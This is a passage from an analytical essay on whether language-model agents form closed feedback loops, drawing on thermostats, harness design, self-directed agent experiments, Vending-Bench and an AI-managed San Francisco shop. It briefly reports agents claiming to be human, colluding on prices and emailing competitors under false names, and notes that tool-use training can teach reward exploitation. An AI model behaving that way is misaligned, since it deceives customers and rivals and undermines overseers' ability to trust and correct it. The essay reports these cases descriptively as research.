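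The claim that nobody can list the possibilities in advance is harder to assess. An agent with a fixed interface and a limited lifetime has finitely many possible histories, and a large enough table could specify what it does in each. Jaeger and colleagues would deny that an organism's interface is fixed, and over evolutionary time they are clearly right, since animals have acquired eyes and wings. But they accept that a program can imitate or approximate an organism. So their argument does not identify anything an agent does within one lifetime that a program could not.

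They also warn against confusing a simulation with the thing it represents. A simulated furnace produces no heat. However, the chip in a digital thermostat is not simulating a thermostat, because the command it computes turns on a real furnace.

### Unpredictability as a mark of agency

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, also tries to distinguish agents from mere mechanisms, but uses the theory of computation. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by running it. Azadi argues that every autonomous agent can carry out such processes, and that some questions about its future are *undecidable*, meaning that no single method answers all of them correctly.

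Azadi defines an autonomous agent as a system whose internal states do not depend only on its present input, whose actions depend partly on those states, and which both reads from and writes to its environment. The proof treats the environment as the tape of a Turing machine. An agent that reads and writes on such a tape could run any program, so predicting whether it will ever reach a certain state would require solving the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in general.

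The thermostat is a counterexample. With its stored command and its exchange of signals with the room, it appears to meet all three conditions, yet we can determine which states it will reach by following it for 128 steps. The proof needs an unlimited tape and a rule as versatile as a universal computer's, and the definition guarantees neither. Azadi adds in places that the agent must be able to achieve arbitrary goals, but this assumes most of the computing power that the theorem is supposed to derive.

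The formal definition of irreducibility also has a flaw. It requires the shortest program that produces the outcome from the input to be about as long, in bits, as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is itself a program that produces the outcome, and it can be much shorter than that. If a 100-bit program runs for a million steps, about 100 bits are enough to specify its outcome from the input, so the process fails the test by a wide margin, however hard it is to predict. The informal definition, which concerns speed, avoids this problem.

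Even with these repairs, the argument would not exclude computers, which are the standard example of systems with undecidable behaviour. Azadi's minimal agent is itself "a computational system". The paper nevertheless denies that artificial intelligence can have genuine agency, based on Jaeger's work instead of its own theorems.

Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources. If the agent and its environment are both finite and follow fixed rules, we could find out whether they will ever reach a given state by running them until a state repeats. With 1,000 bits between them, that could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so their future might be unpredictable in practice, but only because computing it would take too long.

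## Do agents built on language models close the loop?

A language model is a program that receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. It does this once and stops. A loop forms only when something carries the model's output back to its input, which can happen in three ways:

| Loop | What comes back to the model | How soon | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
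| Text generation | The tokens it has just written | At the next token | Computation per token, and how much text the model can take in |
| Tool use | The results of commands it has written | Seconds to days | What the surrounding program passes on, and the time and money each step takes |
| Training | Changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output | During a training run, or with the next version | Computation, and the developers' choice of data |

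Training a language model takes far more computation than using it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, needs about 350 trillion operations to read a 1,750-token essay and write a 250-token summary. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, enough for about 900 million such summaries.

### Text that feeds on itself

To write a sentence, a program picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The room is cold, so turn the furnace", the model may produce "on", and that word influences everything that follows. The *context window* is the most text the model can take in at once.

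If nobody else adds any text, the model receives only its own words. Its observations then contain nothing new, so its actual plasticity is zero, as it was for the networks that Lewandowski and colleagues tested in an environment that echoed their actions. The loop still counts as closed, because changing "on" to "off" would change the rest of the text. But the loop does not include the room, so the model can keep writing that the furnace is burning when the wire to it has snapped.

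### The loop that was missing in 2023

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, asked how well language models fit active inference, the theory in which a system reduces the gap between its predictions and its input by learning and by acting. They argued that the models act on the world. People publish text that models write and carry out plans that models suggest, and some of the effects show up in later models' training text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier online essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People who learn the explanation repeat it in papers and blogs, and training on those texts makes the next model more likely to give the same explanation.

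This loop was slow, because developers trained a new model only about once a year, and most effects of the old model never reached the new one's training. By contrast, Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, what you see changes immediately when you move your hand. The essay concluded that the action loop was open. It added that closing the loop happens in the world outside the model, as it does for a thermostat.

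One reply to the essay argued that the context window already provides a loop. The model reads the window and writes in it, and its environment is whatever else writes there, such as a person. Suppose a model is writing a history of tools and an outside process keeps inserting unlikely words. The model will steer the text back towards a plausible history, and if the inserted words are about bronze, it will start describing the Bronze Age. The reply conceded that a model usually changes its own input directly, whereas other agents must first change their surroundings. But a model can also output a question and receive an answer from someone else.

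A question and its answer do form a closed loop, so the reply is right about conversations. Kulveit and colleagues themselves counted use of the context window and web search as minimal versions of the loop, but they were concerned with learning. A conversation does not change the model's weights, so anything the model picked up is unavailable in the next conversation unless it has been stored.

They expected developers to close the training loop by letting model output back into the public text used for training, by training on conversations with users, or by updating the model continuously as people use it. They also predicted that faster feedback would make models more aware of themselves. Similarly, someone who could see only the pictures from dozens of security cameras could find themselves in the pictures by waving a hand.

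Tool use has since become common. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the first wave of projects that turned language models into agents came in the spring of 2023. By November 2024, Anthropic had published a standard way to connect models to tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers increasingly train models on the outcomes of multi-step tool use, so the models learn from the results of their own actions. But developers choose the tasks for this training, and a mistake in a real shop changes the weights only if somebody later trains a model on it.

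### Tools in a loop

For years, engineers used "agent" in so many senses that the word was hard to use. Willison had gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is anything the program around the model can run on request, such as a web search or a payment. Engineers call that program a *harness*.

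Suppose the goal is to keep a shop stocked with candles. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request to check the stock. The harness runs the check and adds the result, "4 candles left", to the record. The model reads this and writes an order for more, which the harness sends. The cycle continues until it meets a stopping condition.

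The growing text serves as short-term memory, and the harness can add tools for saving and finding notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on written instructions and photographs.

Unlike text generation, this loop includes the outside world. A model in it can also pass the causal test that the thermostat failed when wired to an air conditioner. If the temperature reading drops after every "on", the model can infer that the wiring is wrong and try "off", with no change to its weights.

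Willison's definition does not specify who sets the goal, because one model often sets goals for another. It describes a way of building software, not agency in the human sense. Willison denied that these systems can form their own goals or take responsibility for their decisions.

### Control outside the model

The harness handles much of the control in such a system. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, it typically writes the prompts, stores the memory, controls which tools the model may use, retries failed steps and determines when to stop. The model influences all this only through the text it writes. The "cut" is the boundary between the model and the harness, by analogy with Descartes's separation of mind and body.

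Brains evolved to regulate behaviour, and their predictions developed to serve that purpose. The circuits that choose actions constantly receive signals about the state of the body and errors in its movements. Developers of language-model agents worked in the opposite order, training a predictor first and adding control afterwards. Unlike a brain, such an agent has a boundary between the model and the harness, and everything that crosses it has to be text or structured data. If the model is unsure whether an order went through, the harness can allow for this only if the model writes down its uncertainty in a form the harness can read.

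This narrow channel makes the loop fragile. Rewording a prompt or reformatting the stored notes can change what the agent does, even if the task stays the same. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is until a small repair to the harness greatly improves its performance. The channel also makes the system easier to supervise, because developers can record what passes through it and block particular tools.

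Training on tool use moves some control into the model, which learns when to stop and how to recover from errors. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue, making agents more robust but leaving fewer places where an outsider can check or restrain them. Such training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the reward instead of doing the task.

How much memory a language-model agent has depends on where we draw its boundary, as it does for a person who relies on a notebook. If we draw it around the model alone, the agent has no memory between steps, and its only record of the past is what the harness sends. If we include the harness, the stored notes belong to the agent, and its actions are orders and payments instead of text. For questions about the loop, it is better to treat the model and the harness as one unit, because the loop needs the model to choose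 commands and the harness to carry them out and record them. A developer who changes how the harness stores notes therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same.

### Agent or talking library?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry to language models, and conclude that the models are not agents. They find no individuality, because a model does not produce or maintain itself. They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, because the text only passes through, the model is a fixed set of operations on the text, and the chips work the same way whatever they process.

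Barandiaran and Almendros find no normativity in language models either, because a model that answers badly is in no danger, unlike a bacterium that finds no food. Training adjusts a model according to an error measure that developers chose. They also argue that models can find mistakes in their earlier output if asked, but do not do so unprompted.

They partly concede the point about interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets a model going, and the model then runs to its answer like a ball rolling downhill. But its output becomes part of its input, so a model with memory and tools can change the conditions that drive it as it runs. They also accept that a model can partly check its results against a goal stated in ordinary language, which brings it close to some aspects of human agency. They call such a model a "library-that-talks", because its output resembles purposeful behaviour only as a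 result of learning from text written by people with purposes.

The case for agency in language models starts from the view that thinking consists of drawing conclusions from representations of the world. A person who reads that it will rain concludes that they should take an umbrella. A model can draw the same conclusion, and although it can't pick up an umbrella, it can tell someone else to, or signal a car to close its roof window. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and treats agency as the ability to act on an informational environment and be affected by it, without outside control. By this standard, he considers language models to be agents, though not intelligent ones.

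Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this is too generous, because not everything a system puts out is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. The comparison does not fit a tool-using model very well, because the model's next command depends on the result of its last one, whereas the wind pushes people regardless of what they have learned. A model with a harness is an agent under the definitions that require only two-way influence or a target.

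Their objection about individuality is stronger, since people supply the electricity, the chips and the repairs. But it assumes that an agent must maintain itself, and evidence about how well a model uses its tools cannot settle whether that is true. Experiments can, however, test their claim that models do not detect their own mistakes.

### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the harness immediately started it again with that note and its earlier messages. The model's only tools let it save and search notes in a permanent store and message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations.

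In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it wrote philosophically about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote about its own nature.

In one run, o3 studied how ants lay scent trails, invented a search algorithm that uses a repellent scent, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs. This counts against the claim that models never notice their mistakes, although the harness prompted it to reflect and plan after every cycle. The model also predicted that its algorithm would fail much less often than the ordinary version, but its environment gave it no way to check.

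In another run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. It recorded the failure and planned an easier test, in which it would predict only the general type of action. The result did change what the agent did next, although the result concerned only the agent itself.

All 18 runs lasted the full ten cycles, but they could hardly have stopped, because the harness restarted the model each time. They also put little strain on memory, since even the wordiest model produced only about 83,000 characters of responses per run, or roughly 14,000 English words. The prompt also gave the models some direction by describing them as agents designed for continuous exploration. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes a similar point, that the program and the prompt still limit which tasks agents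 choose for themselves.

### A simulated year

Longer runs give errors more time to build up. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and ends up with eggshells in the mixture and the mixture in the fridge. Petersson (2026) reports in *Vending-Bench* that Vending-Bench 2 lasts 2,000 turns, while the other tests in the comparison last 175 or fewer. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and can never repair a mistake has an 84% chance of completing 175 steps without an error, but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000. To do well on the longer test, an agent therefore has to notice and correct its mistakes.

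Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which created the test. In the original version, an agent ran a simulated vending machine business. The Decoder reported that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Typically the agent misjudged its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not. It then repeated itself or gave up, and rarely recovered. The failures occurred whatever the size of the context window, so running out of room was not the main cause. A false belief about a delivery breaks the loop much as a thermometer stuck at one reading does.

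The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* defines the score as the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and produces 60 to 100 million tokens per run. It can see at most 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of what it writes. The harness trims the text automatically, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders.

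Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each finished with more than $7,000. They kept a business going for a year through thousands of messages, with almost none of them in view at any one time. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and the models fell short because they negotiated poorly, did not check suppliers carefully enough and did not stick to a strategy.

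*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported a contest among three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each ran a competing vending machine for a simulated year, and they could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, which is not directly comparable with the earlier scores because competitors can take one another's customers. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. Each agent's environment therefore included competitors that adjusted to its actions.

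### Five months in a real shop

Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real businesses. It started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and expanded to shops and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). At first the vending machine lost money, and the agent gave customers steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a larger project, a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company credit card.

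Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI store manager, observes through security cameras, email and a phone line. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Stan says the underlying model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 during the events that made it known in August 2026.

Some of Luna's loops worked quickly. When the only employee in the shop wrote that they were going out, Luna told them to stay. A camera then showed the shop empty with the door open, and Luna reported the incident to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes these messages.

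Luna failed to sustain a slower loop. It had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes, and Luna excused each delay as it happened. The handbook was still in storage but was no longer in the text the model was working from. Luna kept receiving and answering messages about lateness, but the rule no longer affected the replies, as if a thermostat had kept switching the furnace on and off after losing its target temperature.

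Saving the handbook was not enough, because nothing prompted Luna to look for it. In the grid experiments of Martin and colleagues, an agent came across its own trail by moving around. But an agent has to search for a file in a memory store, and it has little reason to search for a rule that is no longer in its context.

Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. It found the rules and proposed a verbal warning. A staff member then wrote that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place and asked whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that message, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson admitted the question was leading, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). Stan writes that Luna had been issuing warnings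 for months, but no earlier formal step appears in the log that Mint quotes.

So the loop that finally dealt with the lateness included the staff as well as Luna. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, states that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to the Board when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. According to the shop's logs, it also needed regular direction from a member of staff. Both accounts may be accurate, since ordering greeting cards takes one decision, while dealing with repeated lateness means applying the same rule for months. We can treat Luna alone as the agent that placed the orders, but the agent responsible for the dismissal would have to include the people who reminded it.

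The shop opened in March 2026, and five months later its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight more months. The rent for the full three-year lease is $270,000, so the shop can stay open that long only if Luna starts to make a profit or Andon Labs puts in more money. Petersson attributed the losses partly to Luna's management and business decisions.
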